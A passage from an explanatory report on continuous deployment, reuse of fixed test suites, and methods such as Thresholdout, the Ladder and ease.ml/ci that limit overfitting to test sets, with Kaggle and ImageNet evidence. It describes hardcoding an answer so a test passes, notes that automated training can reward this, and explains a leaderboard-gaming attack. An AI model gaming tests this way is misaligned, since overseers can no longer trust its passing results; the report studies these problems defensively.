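# Continuous deployment and the repeated use of fixed tests

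## Continuous deployment and what a passed test shows

In continuous deployment, every software change that passes a set of automated checks goes straight to users, often many times a week. It is part of DevOps, a wider practice in which the people who write software and the people who run it work together on frequent, automated releases. The decision to release each version is based on test results, without a manager's approval. The tests are usually much the same each time. A set of tests that stays unchanged across successive versions is called a fixed test suite.

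A pass on a fresh test is good evidence that a version works, but it is weaker evidence if the team has already run the test against hundreds of earlier versions and the developers know every question. How much weaker depends on what the team did with the earlier results, and in bad cases the pass provides almost no evidence.

### One change, from commit to release

Suppose a programmer at an online shop changes the code that calculates delivery charges. The programmer commits the change, which means recording it in the team's shared store of code. A server then builds the program and runs the tests. Merging changes often, and automatically building and testing the program after each one, is called continuous integration (CI).

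The tests come in layers. Unit tests call single functions, for example to check that a two-kilogram parcel to Leeds costs £4.50. Functional tests send whole requests to the system and check the replies, and browser tests click through a purchase as a customer would. Nearly all of them double as regression tests, which a team reruns after a change to check that what worked before still works. "Regression" has its ordinary sense here. DevelopSense's *Regression Testing and Discipline* (2020) explains that any change may cause quality to slip backwards, so it seems sensible to aim some testing at that risk.

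Most of this testing is verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Automated suites are much worse at validation, which checks that the system does what its users need. For example, a delivery charge can match its specification to the penny and still drive customers away because it appears only on the last page. The programmer can also read every test in the suite, because the tests are stored with the code, whereas neither the developers nor any training process can see a held-out test or tune against it.

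Under the strict rule in O'Reilly's *Continuous Deployment*, every change merged into the main branch of the code goes to users if it passes every quality gate, and the release is automatic. Continuous delivery, also abbreviated CD, automates the same steps except the final decision to release, which a person makes.

Instagram's engineers automated that last step gradually. Their script picked a commit that had passed its tests, tried it on a few machines (a "canary" release), and then sent it to the rest. Normally, the engineer on duty just answered "yes" a couple of times. So the team let a program answer, at first only while someone watched and later unsupervised, according to Instagram Engineering's *Continuous Deployment at Instagram*. After release, a team monitors error rates and complaints, and goes back to the old version if they look bad.

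### Fifty releases a day

Continuous integration spread with the Extreme Programming movement of the late 1990s, but manual testing stood in the way of continuous deployment. Testers worked through written scripts after the developers had finished, which created a bottleneck before every release. Continuous Delivery's *Continuous Testing* points out that this also left developers waiting weeks or months to learn of their mistakes.

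IMVU, a virtual world with chat rooms, made the fully automatic version of continuous deployment famous. Eric Ries, one of the company's founders, wrote in Startup Lessons Learned's *Why Continuous Deployment?* (2009) that IMVU had released new code as often as fifty times a day on average, and that none of his other advice to start-ups had provoked such extreme reactions. Timothy Fitz, an IMVU engineer, published the details, which DevelopSense's *50 Deployments A Day and The Perpetual Beta* (2009) quotes. The test suite had about a thousand test files and took 4.4 hours of machine time, which IMVU spread over 30 to 40 machines to finish in nine minutes. Deploying the code took another six minutes. In a talk transcribed in STVP's *An Argument for Continuous Deployment* (2024), Ries said the whole process took about 20 minutes, most of it spent certifying that the change would not harm the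 business.

Releasing fifty times a day is still unusual. DORA, a Google research programme, surveyed nearly 5,000 people for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Of those who answered on release frequency, 16.2% said their organisation released several times a day, and 44.6% said at least once a week. Almost a quarter released less than once a month. CI/CD pipelines are far more common than such frequent releases. In a 2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, 83.4% of respondents who use DevOps practices run these pipelines, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*.

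More recent data on pace come from CircleCI, which sells a CI service. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), drew on 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. The median workflow on a main branch ran about 1.7 times a day, and the busiest 5% ran 10.4 times as often. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, rightly warns against reading these counts of pipeline runs as releases. For this report, though, pipeline runs are more useful than releases because they show how often teams use a test suite to answer the same kind of question.

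### What a pass is worth

The evidential value of a pass is how much it should change one's estimate of the chance that the system is good. Suppose one in ten of a team's versions is faulty, and its test suite passes 99% of good versions and 20% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 versions, 891 of the 900 good ones pass, as do 20 of the 100 faulty ones. Of the 911 versions that pass, 20 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2.2%.

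Now suppose the developers tune their work to the suite until 90% of faulty versions pass. The suite still passes 891 good versions, but it also passes 90 faulty ones. The chance that a passing version is faulty is then 90/981, or 9.2%, so the team learns almost nothing from a pass.

| Out of 1,000 versions, 100 of them faulty | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Good versions that pass | 891 | 891 |
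| Faulty versions that pass | 20 | 90 |
| Chance of a fault, given a pass | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Chance of a fault, given a fail | 90% | 53% |
| Share of all versions that pass | 91.1% | 98.1% |

How much a pass raises the odds that a version is good depends on the ratio between the pass rates of good and faulty versions. Before tuning, a good version is about five times as likely to pass as a faulty one (0.99 divided by 0.20), so a pass multiplies the odds by about five, from 9 to 1 to about 45 to 1. After tuning, the ratio is 1.1, and a pass raises the odds only to 9.9 to 1. If faulty versions passed as often as good ones, the ratio would be 1 and running the test would be useless. A company shipping fifty versions a day would release roughly one faulty version a day before tuning and four or five after.

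The bottom row of the table is easy to misread, because the pass rate rises as the suite gets worse at separating good versions from faulty ones, and on a dashboard this looks like progress. CircleCI (2026) reported that 76.7% of main-branch runs succeeded in the second quarter of 2026, up from 70.8% in the first. The increase may well reflect better code, but a pass rate also rises when tests miss more faults, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two. The example also holds the share of faulty versions at one in ten, whereas in practice a developer who works to make a test pass often fixes a real problem in the process.

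The nearest public figure for judging which column real teams resemble is DORA's change failure rate, the share of releases that degrade the service and need a fix. The most common answer, from 26% of respondents, was between 8% and 16%, and only about one in six reported a rate below 4%. These changes have already passed the team's checks, so their failure rate is comparable to the 2.2% and the 9.2%, not to the one in ten at the start. Most teams are closer to the weak suite than the strong one. That doesn't prove that their suites have become less effective through repeated use, because some were probably never any good, and some teams may start with faults in far more than one in ten changes.

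### How the value wears away

A test suite can lose its value through repeated chances to pass, adaptive reuse, or age. A team may face all three problems at once, but distinguishing them is useful because their remedies differ.

The more faulty versions a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will pass. A better suite than the one above might pass only 5% of faulty versions. If a team runs it on 20 faulty candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if nobody cheats or looks at the results. The harm is greatest where a team keeps submitting until something passes. If one version in ten is faulty, a version that passes on its first and only attempt has a 0.6% chance of being faulty. If the team allows up to 20 attempts and ships whatever passes, and no attempt fixes the fault, that chance rises to about 6.7%.

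That calculation assumes that each attempt is an independent draw. This is not true of an ordinary program with an ordinary fault, because the same test on the same code gives the same result, so a rerun adds nothing. Chance matters when the team scores a system on a sample of data, when the system's behaviour varies from run to run, or when a test is flaky, meaning that it sometimes fails when nothing is wrong with the code. IMVU was worried about flaky tests. *Continuous Deployment* (Windley, 2009) quotes Fitz's estimate that 15,000 test cases run about 70 times a day come to a million a day, so even a one-in-a-million flake would halt deployment about once a day. Rerunning a failed test until it passes creates the opposite problem, because each rerun gives an intermittent fault another chance to go undetected.

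AI systems make this worse, because the same input can produce different outputs. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls a single passing run "weak evidence" for such systems and recommends that teams look for consistently high scores across many inputs over weeks. This is sound advice for ruling out luck if the team counts every run, but repetition hurts if the team counts only the run that passed. A long record of high scores on the same questions also gives no protection against developers who have learned those questions.

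Test reuse means judging more than one version of a system on the same test data. It becomes adaptive when earlier results influence what the team builds and tests next. Adaptive reuse can lead to teaching to the test, which means changing a system so that it passes a known test without gaining the quality the test stands for. In the earlier example of the parcel to Leeds, the programmer's quickest repair after the test fails is to add a line of code that returns £4.50 for a two-kilogram parcel to Leeds. The test then passes, but the system still gives the wrong price for every parcel to York. Few programmers would do anything so crude on purpose, but milder forms are easy to fall into, and an automatic training process that rewards passing tests can produce the crude form without anyone intending it.

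The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

An honest repair can have the same effect. In the position paper *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describe a fatal crash in 2023 that involved an automated driving system and a parked fire truck with its lights on. They infer that the maker probably patched that case, because no similar fire-truck crashes came to light afterwards. In 2025 the same system was involved in a crash with a parked school bus. The inference about the patch is loose, but narrow fixes of this kind are familiar. After such a patch, a regression test with a fire truck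 would have passed, but the maker needed to test whether the system stops for service vehicles standing in traffic with people nearby.

A test suite can age without any feedback. The shop starts to sell abroad and its customers move to their phones, but the suite still checks parcels to Leeds. Even if the shop didn't change, the suite would become less useful, because the bugs that remain are the ones its tests don't find. The software engineer Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox in the 1990 edition of *Software Testing Techniques*, comparing these bugs to insects that survive a pesticide.

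The paradox is that a pass can become less informative while the product improves. Of the 100 faulty versions in the example, the suite caught 80 and missed 20. Suppose the developers learn from their failures and stop making 70 of the mistakes that the suite can catch. Only 30 versions in 1,000 are now faulty, and the suite catches 10 of them. The product is much better, and users of the versions that pass are slightly better off, but the improvement happened before the test run. A pass now lowers the chance of a fault from 3% to 2.0%, a cut of about a third, whereas it used to cut the risk by more than three quarters.

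Adding a test for each new failure slows this decline, with diminishing returns. Chang and colleagues model the process as a collector trying to complete a set of cards by buying them at random. If a system fails in M distinct situations, and each round of use turns up one at random, then finding and repairing them all takes on average M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) rounds, assuming every repair works. For 100 situations that is about 519 rounds, with the last situation alone taking 100 of them. If the 100 situations share ten underlying causes, and the developers try to repair the cause each time, the same reasoning gives about 59 rounds even when only half of the attempts succeed. These estimates are too low because the model assumes that all failures are equally likely and ignores the chance that a repair breaks something else.

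### The case for a fixed suite

Teams have good reason to freeze a test suite deliberately, because old faults can come back when someone restores an earlier file or merges two changes that were each harmless alone. A test written for a particular fault is excellent at spotting that fault. If a known bug returned in one version in ten and its test missed it 1% of the time, a version that passed would have about a 0.1% chance of containing the bug. This stays true however often the team runs the test, provided that nobody writes code to fool it.

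A fixed suite also makes versions comparable. If version 41 scores 96% and version 42 scores 91% on the same questions, something about the system probably got worse. If the questions had also changed, developers couldn't tell whether the system or the questions caused the drop.

Comparability matters most when the system changes without the team changing it. Many products now contain a large language model (LLM) that an outside supplier runs and updates on its own schedule. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), a proposal from January of that year, addresses this problem in an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. The assistant is allowed to explain how to set up a visit schedule but must not give medical advice. A new model version or revised help documents can change its answers with no visible change in the host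 program's code, which undermines the existing validation in a regulated product.

Zhou proposes a frozen regression suite, a compact set of cases that covers the core tasks and failures the team has seen before. It draws on tests of factual accuracy, refusals, privacy and bias. The suite runs automatically after any change to the model, its supplier, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after any major update to the documents themselves. Since an LLM seldom words an answer the same way twice, the team compares versions by checking for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or more leakage of sensitive data, instead of requiring identical text. The team records the result as grounds for accepting the update or rolling it back.

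In the same proposal, Zhou warns that static sets of forbidden requests go stale as models and usage change, and recommends attacking the assistant continually and turning the successful attacks into new regression tests. However, adding cases to a fixed test makes its score no longer comparable with earlier ones. The obvious solution is to keep the old cases as a block and report the new ones separately. It is unknown whether the whole scheme reduces incidents. Zhou says that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations, and the proposal sets no thresholds for passing.

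A frozen suite used this way supports the claim that old faults have not returned. People often take it to support the much larger claim that the system is good, and IMVU's critics noticed the difference early. In March 2009 the software tester Michael Bolton read about the company's fifty daily releases and tried the product. In about 25 minutes, with a colleague testing alongside for 15, Bolton collected more than two dozen complaints, including a sign-up page that rejected valid details and a mute button that did nothing while loud music played. A commenter writing as an IMVU employee under DevelopSense's post conceded the point about bugs. The commenter said that continuous deployment let the company write software that was "regression free", but "it sure doesn't gift you high quality software."

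The commenter added that most users would ignore most of what Bolton had found, and that IMVU did employ human testers, who examined new features outside the automated release process. Another reader searched for fans of IMVU and found plenty, some of whom had made videos. The same reader also looked for complaints and found one unhappy user, who wasn't objecting to bugs, and a section of IMVU's forums where users had reported some serious bugs. Neither Bolton's list nor repeated passes of the thousand test files could settle whether IMVU was good, because that is a question of validation, and the people to ask were the customers.

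Zhou turns to other evidence for the larger claim. In high-risk uses, the assistant would first run alongside the existing process, answering whatever questions staff ask. The team would record and check its answers, but nobody would act on them at this stage.

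## ease.ml/ci: a build system that limits how often a test set is used

Adaptive reuse makes a test less reliable because developers learn something about the test from each result. They learn more from seeing that a version scored 91.37% than from seeing only that it failed. Two papers from 2015 showed how to measure and limit how much information the results reveal. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich and several partners applied this theory in ease.ml/ci, a CI system for machine-learning models. The system calculates how many labelled examples a team needs for a planned number of test runs, and it alerts the team to supply new data once those runs are used up.

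### How checking can ruin a test

Machine-learning developers usually train a model on one part of their data and keep back the rest, the holdout set, to estimate how well the model will do on cases it has never seen. The estimate is sound the first time the holdout set is used. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used pure noise to show that reusing the set can make the estimate unreliable.

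They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, and put half of the records in the holdout. Nothing can predict a random label, so every model has a true accuracy of 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each one on the holdout, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in both, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. This classifier's accuracy on the holdout was over 63%.

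About 500 of the 10,000 worthless attributes will meet that threshold in both halves of the data by chance. The analyst chose each one because it correlates slightly with the holdout labels, and together these correlations add 13 points of accuracy that disappear on fresh data. Checking each attribute on the holdout inflates the final score, even though it looks like good practice.

Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a model is, and the program follows these steps:

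1. Compute the answer on the training data and again on the holdout.
2. Compare the gap between the two answers with a threshold, such as four percentage points, blurred by some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, return the training answer. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, return the holdout answer with random noise added, take one unit from a fixed budget, and draw new noise for the threshold.
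5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person's record. Here the records are test examples. If swapping one example for another would barely change the probability of any answer, the analyst can't learn much from the answers about the quirks of that sample. A question uses up budget only when it exposes overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data better than it fits new data. An analyst who seldom overfits can therefore ask a huge number of questions.

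On the random data, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the formula in the paper's main theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout records to guarantee answers to 100 questions to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The experiments used 10,000 records and less noise than the proof requires.

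The same paper has a simpler argument that needs no noise. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout fits into k bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, it can lead to at most 2^k different next models. If the holdout is misleading about any given model with probability β, it is misleading about the model the analyst actually builds with probability at most 2^k × β. Short or predictable answers therefore protect the test, because they limit the number of possible next models. For example, there are about 4.3 billion possible sequences of 32 yes-or-no answers, but only 5,489 contain three or fewer yeses.

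### The Ladder

Public competitions have the same problem. On Kaggle, entrants submit predictions repeatedly, and a leaderboard shows how well each submission matches a set of hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb such a leaderboard without a model. The entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. Each of these guesses agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines the small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, a thousand random submissions are enough to reach an apparent accuracy of about 61%, while the true accuracy is still 50%.

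Kaggle's defences at the time were limiting how often entrants could submit, rounding the scores, and using a second hidden set for the final ranking. Rounding gives little protection because, with 4,000 labels, the attack works even if the published scores are off by 1.6 percentage points.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the margin is five percentage points, the score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. About 360 bits can record the history of scores for a thousand submissions, whereas a thousand scores with five decimal places take more than 16,000.

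On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error rises with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times larger after 10,000 submissions than after 100. Under the Ladder, the guaranteed limit on the error rises by only about a quarter over the same range. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack against a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, the scores stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo competition, and the ranking barely changed.

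The Ladder's drawback is that entrants don't hear about small improvements. This is unavoidable to some extent. Other theorists had shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can keep answering accurately once the number of adaptive questions goes much beyond the square of the number of test examples. The Ladder avoids this limit by not giving most submissions their own score.

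### Two teams and a release condition

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues applied this theory to the build server in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019). They had already written tools that speed up machine learning, and they warned in their conference slides that careless users of such tools get only a more powerful "overfitting machine".

ease.ml/ci assumes two teams. An integration team supplies the test set and writes the condition for release. A development team trains and commits models but never sees the test data. Each commit triggers a build, as in ordinary CI, and the system checks whether the new model meets the condition.

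A condition can refer to the accuracy of the new model (n), the accuracy of the old one (o), and the share of examples on which their predictions differ (d). A team can use these to require a minimum accuracy, an improvement on the last version, or stable predictions between versions. For example, the condition n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01 requires the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one, and requires the system to measure the difference to within one point.

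That one point is the error tolerance, written ε (epsilon). The integration team also chooses δ (delta), the largest acceptable probability that any measurement is off by more than ε. A reliability of 0.9999 in the test script corresponds to δ = 0.0001.

The model passes if the measured gain is above three points and fails if it is below one point. In between, the data aren't enough to tell whether the model should pass, so the team chooses in advance how the system handles these cases. It rejects the model in "fp-free" mode (free of false positives) and accepts it in "fn-free" mode (free of false negatives).

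In fp-free mode, δ is the maximum probability that any model passes without meeting the condition over the test set's lifetime. With δ = 0.0001, the chance that at least one of the 20 faulty candidates in the earlier example passes falls from 64% to at most 0.01%.

The integration team also chooses how much the developers hear:

- With "full" feedback, developers see a pass or a fail after every commit.
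- With "none", the result goes to someone else, such as the integration team.
- With "firstChange", developers see each result, but as soon as a failing build gives way to a passing one, the system requires a new test set.

The computer scientist Adrian Colyer was puzzled by the second option. In a blog review with the same title as the paper, Colyer (2019) asked how developers would know that a model needs more work if nobody shows them the result, and concluded that the hidden mode is useful mainly as a check before release. That is a fair description, but such a check is often what a team needs. Developers can still judge progress on their own data, and the test set stays useful for longer if they don't use its results to guide their changes.

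In every mode, the system counts how many times the test set is used. When the allowed uses run out, it sends an alarm, for example by email, and the integration team has to supply a new test set. The developers then receive the old one and can freely study their models' errors on it, so its labels remain useful.

### How many labels it takes

The number of examples a test set needs depends on ε, δ, the number of models and the feedback. Each example needs a label, the correct answer, which a person usually has to provide. The derivation starts with one model and one accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the accuracy measured on N independent examples exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε:

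chance of error ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, this is 9.21 divided by 0.0002, or about 46,000 labels.

Now suppose the team wants to test H models and the developers hear nothing. Each model is another chance for the test to mislead. The probability that at least one measurement goes wrong is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. To keep the sum below δ, the team allows each model a failure probability of only δ/H:

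N = ln(H/δ) / (2ε²)

For 32 models this comes to about 63,000 labels. The increase is modest because the number of models enters only through its logarithm.

Pass/fail feedback changes the count. Developers who hear that their first model failed will build a different second model from the one they would have built after a pass. There is one possible first model, then two possible second models, four possible third models and so on, which makes just under 2^H in total. The developers will submit only 32 of these, but the test data influence which 32. The test therefore has to be reliable for every model on the list. The list itself doesn't depend on the test data, so the union bound still works, with δ/2^H for each model:

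N = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

For 32 models, that is about 157,000 labels. At a tolerance of five points instead of one, it is 6,279.

| Labels needed at δ = 0.0001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 46,000 | 1,843 |
| 32 models, no feedback | 63,000 | 2,536 |
| 32 models, firstChange | 63,000 | 2,536 |
| 32 models, pass/fail after each | 157,000 | 6,279 |
| 32 models, a fresh test set for each | 2,028,000 | 81,000 |

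The firstChange mode needs no more labels than withholding results from developers does, because developers who are still using the test set have seen only failures, so only one history of results is possible at each step. However, each success uses up a test set, so the mode suits a team whose models usually fail.

Each extra pass or fail result requires ln 2 / (2ε²) more labels, which is about 3,500 at a tolerance of one point and 139 at five points. More detailed feedback requires many more. A score with five decimal places has about 100,000 possible values instead of two, so testing 32 models at a tolerance of one point would take 1.9 million labels. Reusing the test set would then require almost as many labels as collecting a new one for each model.

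Many developers nevertheless want detailed feedback. CML (Continuous Machine Learning), an open-source tool, can generate a report with results and metrics for every proposed change. These reports are very useful for finding out what went wrong, but if they include scores on the data used to decide the release, developers are using that data at close to the maximum rate.

A team with a fixed supply of labels can use the formula to calculate how many times it can use a test set. With 60,000 labels, it can get four pass/fail answers at a tolerance of one point, or 55 at a tolerance of two points. Thirty-two uses would last about a month at one commit a day, and less than three weeks at 1.7 runs a day, the rate of the median main-branch workflow in CircleCI's data. IMVU, which made fifty releases a day, would have needed a new test set within the first day.

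### Cutting the labelling bill

From their experience with users, Renggli and colleagues judged that 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 evaluations was reasonable, an amount those users could typically collect in about a day. A one-point tolerance with full feedback requires far more labels, and comparing two models increases the number further. To estimate the difference between two accuracies to within one point, the system has to estimate each to within half a point, which raises the requirement for 32 models to about 642,000 labels, or 267,000 without feedback.

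Successive versions of a model usually give the same prediction on most examples, so comparing them can require far fewer labels. Where the old and new models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the example contributes nothing to the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on at most 10% of examples, the measured difference varies much less from sample to sample than in the worst case. Bennett's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's but accounts for this lower variation, therefore allows a much smaller sample. For a condition that limits disagreement to 10% and requires a gain of two percentage points, with a tolerance of one point either way, the number of labels needed falls to 29,000 without feedback and 67,000 with it.

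The system can also leave most of the sample unlabelled. It measures disagreement by running both models on the same examples and counting the differences, which takes no labels. People then need to label only the examples on which the models disagree. Renggli and colleagues call this active labelling, and for a single commit it reduces the number of labels needed to 2,188, a tenth of the sample.

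These savings depend on each new model making mostly the same predictions as the one it replaces. If a team switches to an entirely different design, the two models may disagree on a third of all examples, and most of the benefit disappears. This is unfortunate because a team most needs a careful comparison when it completely redesigns its model.

### Eight versions of an emotion classifier

Renggli and colleagues tried the system on the development history of an entry in the SemEval-2019 language-processing competition. The task was to classify the emotion in a user's message as happy, sad, angry or other. The developers had produced eight versions, and the test set contained 5,509 examples.

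With a tolerance of two points and δ = 0.002, the standard formula required 44,268 labels for seven comparisons without feedback and about 58,000 with it, roughly eight to ten times as many as the competition provided. Successive versions disagreed on no more than 10% of examples, so the optimised method needed 4,713 labels without feedback. With feedback, it needed 5,204 after the researchers loosened the tolerance to 2.2 points.

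They then ran three release conditions over the eight versions, and under each one the system would have deployed version seven. Version eight had done better on the developers' own data, and they believed it was an improvement, but on the hidden test set it was not.

This is a good illustration of why teams keep a hidden test, but it covers a single project whose history the researchers replayed after the fact, so the developers could not respond to the system's results. The experiment shows that collecting the required number of labels is practical and that a hidden test can reveal a team's mistake. It does not test whether limiting feedback stops developers from gradually tuning to the test, which is what the system was built to do.

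### ease.ml/meter

A pass or fail result gives developers little help in improving a model. They learn more from a validation set, which they can read freely to study the model's mistakes, but they overfit to that too. *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a companion tool that shows how much they have overfit.

The developers work with their validation set, while a separate test set stays encrypted and only the people who label it can open it. After each new model, the tool compares the accuracy on the two sets and shows the size of the gap as one of several signals, typically five. A large gap suggests that the developers have tuned their model to the validation set and should replace that set. The tool also guarantees, with a chosen probability, that accuracy on the test set is close to accuracy in the wider population. After an agreed number of models,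 it requires a new test set and releases the old one.

Five signals reveal more than two, so they require more labels. Hubis and colleagues calculated that testing ten models, with a tolerance of one point and δ = 0.01, would take 380,000 labels with a fresh test set each time and 108,000 with the meter. A second version of the meter shows only the worst gap so far. Its reading can never fall, which cuts the number of possible models from about 12 million to 3,002 and the requirement to 66,000 labels. If the developers also accept a looser measurement when the gap is large, 38,000 labels are enough, the same number that ten models would need with no feedback at all.

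The formulas also imply that a team can need fewer labels if it switches developers partway through. If one developer builds the first five models and another builds the next five, the ordinary meter (with the looser measurement for large gaps) needs 71,000 labels instead of 100,000. The number falls because the second developer starts from the first one's model but knows nothing about the signals that led to it. Keeping those signals from the second developer might be hard if the two work in the same office.

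### What the guarantee leaves out

All these figures assume the test examples are independent draws from the population the model will serve. A thousand messages from one user are much less informative than a thousand messages from different people, but a program that counts labels counts them the same. A team with clustered data needs more labels than the formula gives, sometimes many more.

The population also has to stay the same. The alarm in ease.ml/ci counts only uses, not time, so a test set that the team has used twice in three years still has most of its budget even if customers now write differently. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) name this limitation in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* and suggest that a team could look for such shifts by reversing the procedure and testing one fixed model on a series of new test sets.

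The figure of 2^H holds only if developers learn nothing more than whether a model passed or failed. If a colleague mentions that the last model failed narrowly, or that it did badly on sarcastic messages, they learn more than the one bit that the calculation allows for. In the hidden mode, developers who can see which version customers are using may be able to work out the result themselves. Hubis and colleagues state the assumption for their own tool, giving the example of a labeller who emails the test set to a developer.

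Competitions have a version of this leak that is easier to calculate. The Ladder limits how much information each account receives, so an entrant can get more by opening several accounts and pooling the results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the sample size needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company has a similar problem when ten teams test against the same data and share their results.

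The calculation is too pessimistic in that it guards against a developer who uses every answer as cleverly as possible to fool the test. The 2021 paper calls this the method's main limitation. Few real developers do this, and the measured harm from reusing public test sets is much smaller than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that analysts who consult a holdout only to see whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder by hand. Statisticians who work on medical software have looked for less conservative corrections.

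For safety, the most important limit is that the guarantee covers only the measurement of accuracy. It makes a pass on the thirtieth model as trustworthy as a pass on the first, but a model can meet its accuracy condition and still fail badly on a small group of users. The 2021 paper leaves fairness and robustness as open problems for the whole family of tools.

### From prototype to practice

ease.ml/ci doesn't appear to be in production use anywhere. The easeml project's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, calls the wider ease.ml system "an academic prototype", and the CI repository has eight stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and one copy made by another user. The researchers did try to make it practical. Karlas, Interlandi and colleagues (2020), in *Building Continuous Integration Services for Machine Learning*, presented a version that works with existing development tools.

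The cost of labels is probably one obstacle to adoption. Another may be that the system's main benefit is invisible, since a team that avoids overfitting to its test set sees only lower scores and more requests for data. A team can still use the most valuable part, the sample-size calculator, on its own. The project's code includes it as a small Python library that takes a test condition, a reliability and a planned number of commits, and returns the number of labels to collect before the first commit.

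## Kaggle and ImageNet: measured effects of test reuse

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets far more freely than the ease.ml/ci formulas allow, yet most of their progress has turned out to be real. Hardt (2026), a co-inventor of the Ladder, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that public benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". In 2019, two teams that shared several members measured how much harm the reuse had done.

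### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests use a second hidden test set to decide who wins, which also makes overfitting measurable. Organisers usually split the test examples at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for every example without knowing which part it belongs to, and they see only their public score until the contest ends, so they can't adapt to the private part. If public scores are higher than private scores, overfitting is a likely cause.

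In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 contests that used plain accuracy and averaged the gap between the two scores over all submissions in each contest. Most of these averages lay between −2 and +2 percentage points, spread evenly around zero, as chance alone would produce. In five contests, public scores were on average more than 2 points higher than private scores.

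All five had something wrong with their data. In the worst case, a contest about robots detecting surfaces, the public and private examples didn't come from the same population. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. The other three had a public set of 90 examples or private sets of 209 and 100. Roelofs and colleagues excluded these contests as outliers and noted that the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Excluding them is reasonable, but small test sets are the easiest to overfit, so this leaves out some of the contests where reuse could do the most harm.

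Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores, so the researchers also examined the top tenth in the four most popular contests. In one, about insurance purchases, public accuracy was about a point higher than private accuracy. In a speech-recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, the top entries did slightly better on the private set. With those numbers, the pass/fail formula in ease.ml/ci gives a tolerance of 163 percentage points, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

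A finer statistical test did find traces of overfitting. Large gaps were more common than random splits would produce, most of all among top submissions and least among teams' first submissions. The test wrongly treats submissions as independent, but adaptive reuse would produce this same ordering, so the effect is probably real. It is typically smaller than one percentage point.

Individual entrants can do much worse. In a contest to find signals of the Higgs boson, one team led the public leaderboard and finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows more contests with wide gaps, but some were chosen because their gaps were the widest, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

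Kaggle entrants also know that a private score will decide the winner, so they have a strong reason to distrust a lucky public score. A developer whose release depends on a single reused test has less reason to be careful.

### New photographs for old tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that, by 2019, researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

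For the new CIFAR-10 test set, the researchers took 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals and matched the original mix of keywords. Two of them did the labelling that students had done for the original dataset. For the new ImageNet test set, the researchers collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select the ones that contained a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the final test set had 10,000 images.

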